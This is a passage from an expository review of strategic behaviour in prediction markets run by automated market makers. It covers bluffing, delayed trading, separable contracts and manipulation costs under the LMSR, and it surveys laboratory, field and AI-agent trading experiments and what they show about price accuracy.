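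### Who wants to trade first

If the coins are slightly biased, honest trading does reveal the answer, but traders have a reason to wait. Suppose each coin lands heads with probability 0.6. The opening price is 0.48, the probability that the coins differ. If Alice trades honestly, she moves the price to 0.40 after heads or 0.60 after tails. Bob can then deduce her coin and move the price almost to the correct value of 0 or 1.

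Suppose instead that Alice and Bob each receive a tip about an event with a 50% chance of happening. Each tip is right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent. The table gives the expected profits with b = 100 when both traders are honest.

| | Two tips | Two biased coins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whoever trades first | $19.27 | $1.93 |
| Whoever trades second | $12.65 | $67.30 |

Traders with tips do better by going first, because a second tip that agrees with the first mostly confirms what the price already shows. With coins, the second trader collects the profit from combining the two traders' information, because the first trader's coin is worth little until somebody combines it with the other.

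Chen and colleagues analyse this choice in an LMSR with two outcomes and risk-neutral traders. Each trader has a private piece of information, or signal, such as a tip or the result of a coin toss, and everyone knows how the signals relate to the event and to each other. Their results apply to equilibria, in which no trader could expect to earn more by changing only her own strategy.

In the basic case, Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. Bob is honest because he trades only once, and Alice is honest on her last trade, so the final price reflects both signals. Their combined expected profit is therefore fixed, and Alice does best on her first trade by leaving Bob as little profit as possible. With tips, she does this by revealing hers at once, but with coins, an honest first trade would give Bob $67.30.

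The general results depend on how the signals arise:

- **Conditionally independent signals.** Once we know the outcome, one signal tells us nothing more about another. Chen and colleagues' example is a batch of products in which 1% break within a month if the materials are good and 10% if they are poor. Each buyer knows only whether her own product broke. With any finite number of traders and trades, the only equilibrium is for everyone to reveal their information at the first opportunity.
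- **Independent signals.** The signals are unrelated to each other but jointly determine the outcome, as votes determine an election. If each signal always adds information to the others and somebody trades more than once, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium. If trading can continue indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals everything after a finite number of trades.

### A bluff that pays

Chen and colleagues also work out a case in which Alice sometimes bluffs. The two coins are fair again, but the contract now pays if both land heads, so the price starts at 0.25. To keep the problem simple, they allow Alice only to trade honestly or to act as if she had seen heads on her first trade.

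Suppose she has tails. She knows that the contract will pay nothing, so an honest trade would push the price towards 0. She bluffs by raising it to 0.50 instead. If Bob also has tails, he knows the contract is worthless and pushes the price to 0. If he has heads, he must decide how much to trust her.

In equilibrium, Alice bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. A price of 0.50 therefore means that she has heads with probability 3/4, so Bob raises the price to 0.75 if he has heads himself. Alice then corrects it. With b = 100, her two options are worth the same:

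| Alice has tails | First trade | Last trade, on average | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | +$28.77 | $0 | $28.77 |
| Bluff | −$40.55 | +$69.31 | $28.77 |

Bob isn't fooled on average, since he knows how often Alice bluffs. But an outsider who reads the first price as the probability that both coins are heads will be misled, because that probability is only 0.375 after Alice raises the price to 0.50.

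Chen and colleagues suggest discounting, in which the market multiplies gains and losses on later trades by a factor below 1. If the market paid half as much for Alice's last trade in this example, she would bluff only about 7% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that when two traders with independent signals take turns, discounting makes the expected gap between the price and the fully informed price shrink exponentially in every equilibrium. The proof excludes cases where neither signal is worth anything alone, so it doesn't apply to the market on whether two fair coins differ. Discounting also reduces the payment for late news that traders couldn't have reported earlier.

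### Substitutes and complements

Tips and coins are examples of a more general distinction between substitutes and complements. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, measure the value of a signal by how much it raises a forecaster's expected score. Signals are substitutes if each is worth less the more you know of the others, and complements if each is worth more. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are probably substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when they are close together, and you need both numbers to know whether they are.

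A trader can reveal only part of her signal by making a vague trade, or by randomising as Alice did. Chen and Waggoner therefore call signals strong substitutes if each one's value falls as a forecaster learns more about the others, even when she learns only partial or randomised versions of them. For strong complements, the value rises instead.

Their theorems cover any strictly proper score, any number of traders and any order of trading:

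- If signals are strict, strong substitutes, traders rush in every equilibrium. Each reveals everything before the next newcomer gets a first chance to trade.
- If signals are strict, strong complements, traders delay in every equilibrium that excludes empty threats. Each trader after the first to leave reveals nothing until the trader who leaves just before her has made her last trade.
- If signals are not strong substitutes, there is some order of trading for which rushing is not an equilibrium. The same holds for delay when signals are not strong complements.

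The theorems require that different signals lead to different beliefs, so that traders can infer each other's signals from their trades. The market on whether two fair coins differ fails this condition, because Alice assigns a probability of 0.50 whether she sees heads or tails.

*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) finds the same pattern in a market that uses the logarithmic score, where traders can hide information but not lie. Suppose Alice trades in the first and third rounds and Bob trades in the second. In one equilibrium, she reveals her signal in the first round if their signals are substitutes and in the third if they are complements.

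Real information is often a mix of substitutes and complements. A trader might hold a widely known poll result and one half of a puzzle. She would want to trade on the poll quickly and keep her half of the puzzle for later. Chen and Waggoner show that a sponsor can't always prevent this by choosing a score that turns everyone's information into substitutes.

### Which contracts reveal the truth in the end

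Delay and bluffing matter less if the price eventually reaches the truth. In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) found which contracts guarantee this. The traders in his model are risk-neutral and take turns trading indefinitely. Together they know enough to determine the contract's value, but their signals may be related in any way.

The answer depends on whether the contract is separable. A contract is non-separable if traders can get stuck as Alice and Bob did with two fair coins. More exactly, it is non-separable if, under some prior (a shared set of starting probabilities), every trader expects the same value v whatever she has seen, although the true value may differ from v. If no such prior exists, the contract is separable.

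Ostrovsky proved that the price of a separable contract converges to its true value in every equilibrium. For a non-separable contract, there is at least one prior and one equilibrium in which the price doesn't converge to that value. The result holds for any strictly proper score, with or without discounting.

The proof considers an outside observer who sees every trade but has no private information. The observer's beliefs settle as trading continues. If they settled while the contract's value was still uncertain, separability would guarantee that, whatever the price, at least one trader's information gave her reason to disagree with it. She could then expect to make at least some fixed amount in round after round. This can't happen in equilibrium, because she would already have used such an opportunity.

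The contract on two heads is separable because it pays in only one of the four possible combinations. So Alice may bluff, but she can't keep the price wrong forever. Contracts that pay the sum of the traders' signals, or pay according to whether that sum passes a threshold, are also separable because their value never falls as the sum rises.

A sponsor usually doesn't know who will trade or what they will have seen. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, asked which contracts are separable however information is divided among traders. Very few are. One kind pays one amount in a single state of the world and another amount in all the rest. The other pays its highest amount in one state, its lowest in another and the same middle amount everywhere else. (A state here is a full description of everything relevant, such as both coins,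 so even a simple Yes-or-No question can pay in many states.)

Markets aggregate information better if traders can buy more of it. In one of Galanis and Mikhalishchev's examples, two traders are stuck at a price of 4/7 when the contract is worth 0. If the first trader buys a noisy signal, she may lower the price to 5/14. The second trader knows that she would never have done so in the other state he considers possible, so he works out the truth and moves the price to 0, profiting from a signal he didn't pay for.

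As information gets cheaper, most contracts come to reveal the truth in every equilibrium, however information is divided among traders. A small class may fail to do so even when information costs almost nothing. These contracts, which include the one on whether the coins differ, pay the same amount in two states and either more in two others or less in two others.

Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed that separability also may not be enough when some traders have imprecise beliefs and are averse to ambiguity. A trader who thinks the chance of an event is between 0.4 and 0.6, and judges every bet by its worst case, won't trade at any price in that range. The sponsor's opening price can then affect how much information the market reveals.

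### Three traders, one report

The equilibrium models assume that traders know how their information overlaps. If they don't, a market can count the same evidence several times.

Suppose an event has a 0.50 chance, and a published report about it is right 80% of the time. Three traders read the report, which favours Yes. Each thinks that she is the only one who has read it and that the current price reflects other people's independent evidence.

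The first trader moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80, which is correct. The second sees 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, multiplies by the 4-to-1 odds from the report, and moves the price to 16/17, or 0.941. The third does the same and moves it to 64/65, or 0.985. That price would have been correct if the traders had received three independent tips of the same quality.

| | Price afterwards | Trader's true expected profit, b = 100 |
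| --- | --- | --- |
| First trader | 0.800 | +$19.27 |
| Second trader | 0.941 | −$11.47 |
| Third trader | 0.985 | −$23.21 |

The final price has an expected log loss of 0.85, compared with 0.50 for a price of 0.80 and 0.69 for a price that didn't reflect the report. Traders who knew that the first trader had read the same report would have left the price at 0.80.

They can't learn this from the price alone. A move from 0.50 to 0.80 looks the same whether it came from the published report or from a private tip of equal quality. Partly for this reason, *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes an LMSR that also rewards people for submitting evidence. Traders can submit a belief, evidence or both, and b falls as the quality of the evidence on file rises. In the example, the first trader could file the report, and the others would see that the price already included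 it. Hossain and colleagues suggest having a language model judge the submissions and requiring a deposit from anyone who disputes its verdict.

### Paying to hold the price away from the truth

A trader may also have motives outside the market. A manager might want to keep a project's predicted chance of success high because the company cancels projects with low prices. A farmer who would lose money from rain might buy rain contracts as insurance, with no wish to mislead anyone.

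Under Chen and colleagues' formula for expected profit, a trader in an LMSR who correctly believes p and moves the price from m to p expects to make b × KL(p, m), where KL is the extra expected log loss from the earlier comparison of averages. A trader who instead moves the price from p to m therefore loses the same amount on average.

Suppose everyone else rightly believes that the project has a 0.30 chance, and the manager wants the price at 0.60.

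| | b = 100 | b = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her expected loss for each push from 0.30 to 0.60 | $18.38 | $183.79 |
| What she has to pay up front | $55.96 | $559.62 |
| What others have to pay to push the price back | $69.31 | $693.15 |

Each time other traders push the price back to 0.30, the manager has to pay again to move it. After ten rounds with b = 100, she has lost about $184 on average, and the traders who corrected the price have gained that amount.

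All the costs are proportional to b, so a trader with an outside stake will distort the price less when b is larger. If each percentage point on the final price is worth $1 to the manager, and she can trade just before the market closes, she will raise the price to 0.548 when b = 100 but only to 0.322 when b = 1,000. The larger b also makes the sponsor's worst-case loss ten times as large. In a discounted market, losses on late trades shrink along with the gains, so moving the price just before the close costs less.

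A large b also makes it more expensive to correct the price, so raising b may help the manager if she has thousands of dollars to spend and the people who know better have $50 each. She also pays much less if other traders mistake her purchase for good news. They may then leave the price at 0.60 or even raise it, so she needs only one purchase, which costs her $18.38 on average.

### How strategic traders can help

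The same profit motive also gives informed traders a reason to correct errors. After the three traders had overreacted to one report, a fourth who understood their mistake could have moved the price from 0.985 back to 0.80 and expected to make $34.69, which is what the second and third traders could expect to lose between them. The sponsor's subsidy gives even a single informed trader a reason to act. A manipulator adds to the money on offer, which may attract informed people who would otherwise have stayed away. In 2010, Chen and colleagues described the evidence on whether this happens in practice as mixed.

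Ostrovsky's theorem is the strongest version of this reply, since it covers traders who bluff and delay. But the reply depends on some trader recognising the error and having enough money and time to correct it. The theorem assumes unlimited trades and doesn't give a rate at which the price converges. If traders hold complementary information, much of it may reach the price only in the last trades before the market closes, too late for a sponsor who needed the forecast a week earlier.

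## What experiments and working markets show

Ostrovsky's theorem covers traders who reason perfectly and can trade forever. To measure how close ordinary markets get to the right probability, we need to know that probability. In a laboratory, experimenters hand out the clues, so they can calculate the probability that the combined clues support. In a working market, researchers see only the outcome, so they have to score the market's forecasts of many events or look for other signs of error.

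### Laboratory markets with a known answer

In *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2013) use a sketched graph to make the practical case for market scoring rules, which they expect to stay accurate both when an ordinary market has too few traders and when there are too many separate reports to merge.

Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, tested this with groups of three Caltech students, paid about $35 each. In the simple version, the experimenters secretly picked one of two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 40% of the time. Each student privately saw two to four flips of the chosen coin, and the group had to forecast the next flip.

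Suppose three students each see three flips, and one sees two heads while the others see none. Based only on their own flips, they should forecast 0.35, 0.26 and 0.26. Together they have seen two heads in nine flips, so the right forecast is 0.27. The complex version has three coins in an unknown order, two of them correlated, and the group has to forecast the probabilities of all eight combinations of heads and tails.

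Each group used two of the following four methods, for eight periods each:

- a double auction, where traders post offers to buy and sell, as on an order-book exchange
- a pari-mutuel pool, where the holders of winning tickets split the money, as at a racetrack
- a market scoring rule with the logarithmic score
- a poll with five rounds, which shows everyone the average report after each round and pays them all by the logarithmic score of the final average

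The error in the table is the distance between the group's forecast and the right distribution. The prior is the forecast of someone who knows the coins but has seen no flips.

| | Double auction | Market scoring rule | Pari-mutuel | Poll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, two outcomes | 0.262 | 0.419 | 0.295 | 0.266 |
| Average error, eight outcomes | 0.696 | 0.527 | 0.605 | 0.418 |
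| Periods that beat the prior, two outcomes | 37.5% | 35.5% | 39.3% | 40.6% |
| Periods that beat the prior, eight outcomes | 0% | 25.0% | 4.4% | 31.3% |

With eight outcomes, the market scoring rule beat the double auction (p = 0.002), as Hanson's argument predicts. With two outcomes, the scoring rule had the largest error, though the evidence that it did worse than the double auction is weak (p = 0.092). The poll had the lowest error with eight outcomes, but its lead over the scoring rule could easily be chance (p = 0.324). Each method was tested for only 32 periods in each version of the experiment, and periods played by the same three people aren't independent. The published paper, *Prediction Markets*, also concludes that the poll outperforms the double auction when information is complex.

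The last two rows are the most damaging to the four methods. In the two-outcome version, the right forecast always lies between 0.20 and 0.40. A group that ignored every flip and posted 0.30 would never have had an error above 0.14, but all four methods had average errors of at least 0.26. With eight outcomes, two of the right prices don't depend on the flips: 0.32 for three tails and 0.053 for three heads. Even so, every forecast by every method lay outside the range that any set of flips could justify.

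Healy and colleagues attribute much of the scoring rule's trouble to individual traders. Its forecast is the last trader's report, so one confused student can undo the work of the other two. With two outcomes, 18 of its 32 periods ended on a worse-than-average report. In the poll, 28 periods had worse-than-average final reports, but only 8 had worse-than-average forecasts, because the poll averages reports.

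The subsidy kept people trading. Only one scoring-rule period passed without a trade, compared with 13 in the pari-mutuel pool. Fewer people also seemed to bluff. Healy and colleagues found 5 traders under the scoring rule and 14 in the double auction who first moved the forecast away from the right answer and later towards it.

Prices were slightly more accurate when there was more trading. In the eight-outcome scoring-rule markets, each additional move in an outcome's price was associated with an error about 0.05 lower, but the number of moves explained only 3% of the variation in error.

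Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida (2009), in *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets*, tested simple markets and two kinds of combinatorial market, one of them run by a market maker. They also had individuals report to a scoring rule in isolation, and merged the reports in two ways. An accurate market price might reflect only how well informed the traders were, so this comparison is useful for judging what trading added.

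### Trading order and trading form

*Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Jian and Sami, 2012) compared two forms of the market scoring rule. In one, people typed in probabilities, and in the other they bought and sold shares. The study found no significant difference in performance. Step 1 of the argument proves that the two forms pay the same for the same price change, and the experiment suggests that people also trade about equally well in both.

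Markets in which people traded in a fixed order were more accurate than those in which anyone could trade at any time. In the fixed-order markets, when traders' clues were complements, information reached the price more slowly and people delayed their trades more, as the strategic theory predicts, but they didn't bluff more. The theory's predictions failed in the markets without a fixed order, which are closer to what sponsors run.

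The no-regret theorem's bound holds for orders in any sequence, so it gives no reason to expect the sequence to affect accuracy. A fixed sequence may help because each trader knows who has already traded and can infer more from the price, but this explanation is a guess.

Prices in laboratory markets generally reflect private information poorly. According to the summary in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), Page and Siemroth (2021) examined 664 experimental markets from five studies and found that prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of traders' private information. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* also lists several experiments that found substantial mispricing when traders with different information traded a single asset.

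### AI traders who each hold part of the answer

Galanis replaced the students with language models. Three AI agents with £1,000 each take turns trading in an LMSR with b = 100. Three Yes-or-No facts determine what the contract pays, and each fact is equally likely to be Yes or No. In the first three designs below, each agent knows a different fact. In the last, each agent knows two facts, and each is missing a different one. All the agents know the rules, and their combined knowledge always determines the contract's value.

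The main experiment, in January 2026, ran 3,500 markets with eight models in twelve teams. A further 576 markets in April used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the most capable models. The last two columns show the share of markets whose final price was within 0.1 of the correct price. The January column covers the four teams with the highest benchmark scores.

| Design | Contract pays if | Facts | Right price | January | April |
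| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | at least two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | all three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | 0 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | all three are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 1 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | exactly two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

All four contracts are separable, so ideal traders should bring the price to the right value in every design. Three turns are enough if everyone trades honestly and knows that the others do.

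The very hard design shows where the agents got stuck. Agent 1 sees two Yeses. The contract pays only if its own fact is No, so it should post 0.50. It would have posted 0 if it had seen two Noes, so everyone can infer from the 0.50 that facts 2 and 3 aren't both No. Agent 2 also sees two Yeses and should leave the price at 0.50. If fact 3 had been No, agent 2 would have worked out that fact 2 must be Yes and raised the price to 1. Agent 3 can therefore infer that fact 3 is Yes, that all three facts are Yes, and that the contract is worthless.

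The decisive clue is that agent 2 did not trade. A cost function changes its prices only when somebody buys or sells, so the market maker gets no training data from this turn, and another trader has to notice the missing trade and work out what it means. Two thirds of the April markets in this design ended near 0.50, and another 10.4% ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer. Across all the January markets, 30.3% were confidently wrong.

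Average results look much worse than typical ones. In the first 1,772 markets, the median market gave the right outcome a probability of 0.91, but the average squared error fell only from 0.274 at the opening price to 0.266 at the final price. In the April markets it fell from 0.277 to 0.149.

The LMSR ties traders' combined profit to the change in log loss, so profits give another measure of accuracy. Agents in the first 1,772 markets lost an average of £46 each, or £138 per market. With b = 100, the average log loss therefore rose by 1.38 during trading, from about 0.75 to about 2.1. Galanis reports a mean of 5.18, but that figure was calculated by replacing prices of zero with 10⁻¹⁵, which is lower than the agents' combined £3,000 could have pushed a price. Most of the rise came from a minority of markets that ended with a high price on the wrong outcome.

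Agents traded about 1,000 more shares in nine-round markets than in three-round markets, but accuracy did not differ significantly. Letting agents post public comments or telling them to plan ahead also made no significant difference. Teams with higher benchmark scores had fewer very inaccurate markets, but their median market was no better.

Every market used the LMSR with the same value of b and the same limit on the sponsor's loss. The update rule therefore can't explain why the typical easy market was almost perfect while the typical very hard market was no more accurate than a coin toss.

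### Working markets run by automated market makers

The Gates Hillman market forecast the opening day of a new computer science complex at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Gates Hillman prediction market*, Othman and Sandholm (2013) report that it divided the possibilities an order of magnitude more finely than any earlier prediction market. An automated market maker priced every trade. Othman and Sandholm used records linking trades to people to study how prices responded to official news about the opening.

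Prices reacted to announcements and also moved ahead of them, which suggests that some traders knew or guessed the news early. People could bet on many different days, but the building opened only once, and a single result is far too little to test whether the market's probabilities were right.

DAGGRE and SciCast covered many more questions. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, paid for both. DAGGRE forecast foreign events from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 claims open at a time and 300 users a month. In 2013, Hanson and colleagues planned for SciCast to cover science and technology with about 1,000 claims and 3,000 users a month.

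That comes to three monthly users per claim in both projects, the same size as Healy and colleagues' laboratory groups, although one user can trade on many claims. Hanson designed the scoring rule for such thin markets. DAGGRE paid its users a total of $3,000 a month but didn't base the pay on performance, and the plan for SciCast included no pay. The proof that honest reports are best assumes that traders care about their score, so traders in these projects needed a reason other than money to care.

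The most informative field evidence about LMSR markets comes from Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2024), who, as Galanis describes their work, identified informed traders from trading behaviour alone. These traders were a small minority, and only they earned the profits that an informed trader should earn under this mechanism. Markets with informed traders forecast better than markets without them. All these markets used the same kind of market maker, which suggests that the difference in accuracy came from the traders.

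### How long an arbitrary push lasts

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, deliberately put errors into market prices. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a platform where users mostly play for reputation and for winnings they can give to charity. In each market they randomly chose to bet on Yes, bet on No or do nothing. Each bet moved the price by five percentage points. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

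Manifold doesn't use the LMSR. Its pricing algorithm, which Rasooly and Rozzi call Maniswap in their published plan for the experiment, rests on a constant-product rule. The market maker holds y Yes shares and n No shares, sets the Yes price at n/(n + y), and accepts trades that keep y × n at a constant k. This is still a cost-function market. If the market maker has sold q₁ Yes shares and q₂ No shares, solving the rule for the money it has collected, up to a constant, gives

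C(q) = ½ [q₁ + q₂ + √((q₁ − q₂)² + 4k)].

This function is convex, its prices sum to 1, and the sponsor's loss is at most √k, so Chen and Vaughan's theorem covers it. For small trades near 0.50, it is almost the same as an LMSR with b = √k:

| Moving the price from 0.50 to 0.55 | Shares bought | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant product, 1,000 shares of each kind in reserve | 201.0 | 105.5 |
| LMSR, b = 1,000 | 200.7 | 105.4 |

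If the event really has a 0.50 chance, the buyer's expected loss is about 5 in either market.

The effect of the bets was still visible after 60 days. Prices moved part of the way back, fairly quickly in the first week and then slowly. They recovered more fully in markets with more traders and activity, and in markets whose question also appeared on another platform, where people could find a second estimate. Rasooly and Rozzi's planned follow-up, on Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results, so the lack of real money doesn't explain the persistence.

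A cost function can't correct such a push by itself, because the price moves only when someone trades. The price recovers only if people think it's wrong and bet against it. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, they may not, because traders treat the price as evidence about the event, so a random bet can change what they believe. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a five-point move worked because the price still looked plausible, while a very large move might not persuade anyone.

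Rasooly and Rozzi's result contrasts with an older experiment by Camerer (1998), who placed random bets on racehorses and cancelled them around 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that bettors who see races every day may largely agree on what the odds should be, which makes a strange price easier to recognise.

### What calibration can show about one price

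Rasooly and Rozzi also found that Manifold's prices are well calibrated. This is compatible with their main result, because small errors in individual markets don't much affect calibration over many markets.

If someone pushes the price of an event with a 0.50 chance to 0.55 and it stays there, the expected log loss rises by only 0.005. If this happened in many independent markets, the gap between price and frequency would reach two standard errors only after about 400 events priced at 0.55. If half the pushes went up and half went down, their effects could also cancel in the overall average.

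A calibrated group of prices is right only on average. The events priced at 0.70 may be an equal mix of ones with a 0.90 chance and ones with a 0.50 chance, so that every price is off by 20 points. The calibration record is a good reason to start from a price of 0.70 if we know nothing else about a particular event. We can't tell from the record whether the market for that event had informed traders, or whether somebody made a large arbitrary bet yesterday.

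The number of independent events also matters. With 100 independent events priced at 0.70, the standard error of the observed frequency is 4.6 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is 1.4. Fifty contracts on the states in one American election provide much less evidence than contracts on fifty independent events, because a single polling error can affect them all.

Most evidence from large markets comes from exchanges that don't use market scoring rules. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in work that Galanis cites, found that Kalshi's prices forecast American inflation and GDP releases about as well as, or better than, professional forecasters. But Kalshi and Polymarket both use order books, so the no-regret theorem can't explain how well calibrated their prices are.

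The benchmark can also affect how well a market appears to perform. Healy and colleagues cite an average error of 1.5% for the Iowa Electronic Markets, a long-running university exchange for election bets, compared with 2.1% for polls. They add that Erikson and Wlezien instead compared the market with trends in polls. This is a fairer comparison because a raw poll measures how people would vote today, while the market forecasts the result on election day.

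### Accuracy and low regret come apart

These studies compare people, information, trading rules and whole mechanisms. None isolates the effect of the no-regret property on accuracy or uses regret on trades to predict which markets will be accurate.

We can calculate that regret for the very hard AI design. Suppose the price opens at 0.50 and the first two agents leave it there. The third can push it to within 0.00005 of 0, which is right, push it to within 0.00005 of 1, which is wrong, or do nothing. Either push requires about 990 shares.

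| Third agent's trade | Final Yes price | Log loss | Regret on trades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buys 990 No shares | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | £495 |
| Buys 990 Yes shares | 0.99995 | 9.9 | £495 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.69 | £0 |

The best and the worst forecast have the same regret, and the market with no regret at all has learned nothing.

Comparisons across mechanisms don't support the learning explanation either. Kalshi forecasts well without a cost function, and in the eight-outcome laboratory task a poll did at least as well as the market scoring rule. So a mechanism can be accurate without the learning property. These comparisons don't rule out that the property helps, because the forecasters differed in many other ways.

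A direct test would give similar traders the same clues and change only the market maker's regret. This is hard to arrange because a different pricing rule also changes what traders pay and therefore how they trade. Raising b, for example, both makes the price move more slowly and increases the subsidy. The experiments that compared the LMSR with a Bayesian market maker had this problem. Neither Healy and colleagues nor Galanis varied b, so their results don't test the formulas that link it to bias and convergence.

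The reverse experiment would be easier. Similar groups would get the same clues, with some trading in Nueve and Waggoner's smooth quadratic market and others in an ordinary cost-function market. The two markets have the same regret on any given list of trades but charge traders differently. If prices were more accurate in one market, it would have to be because the difference in charges changed how people traded.
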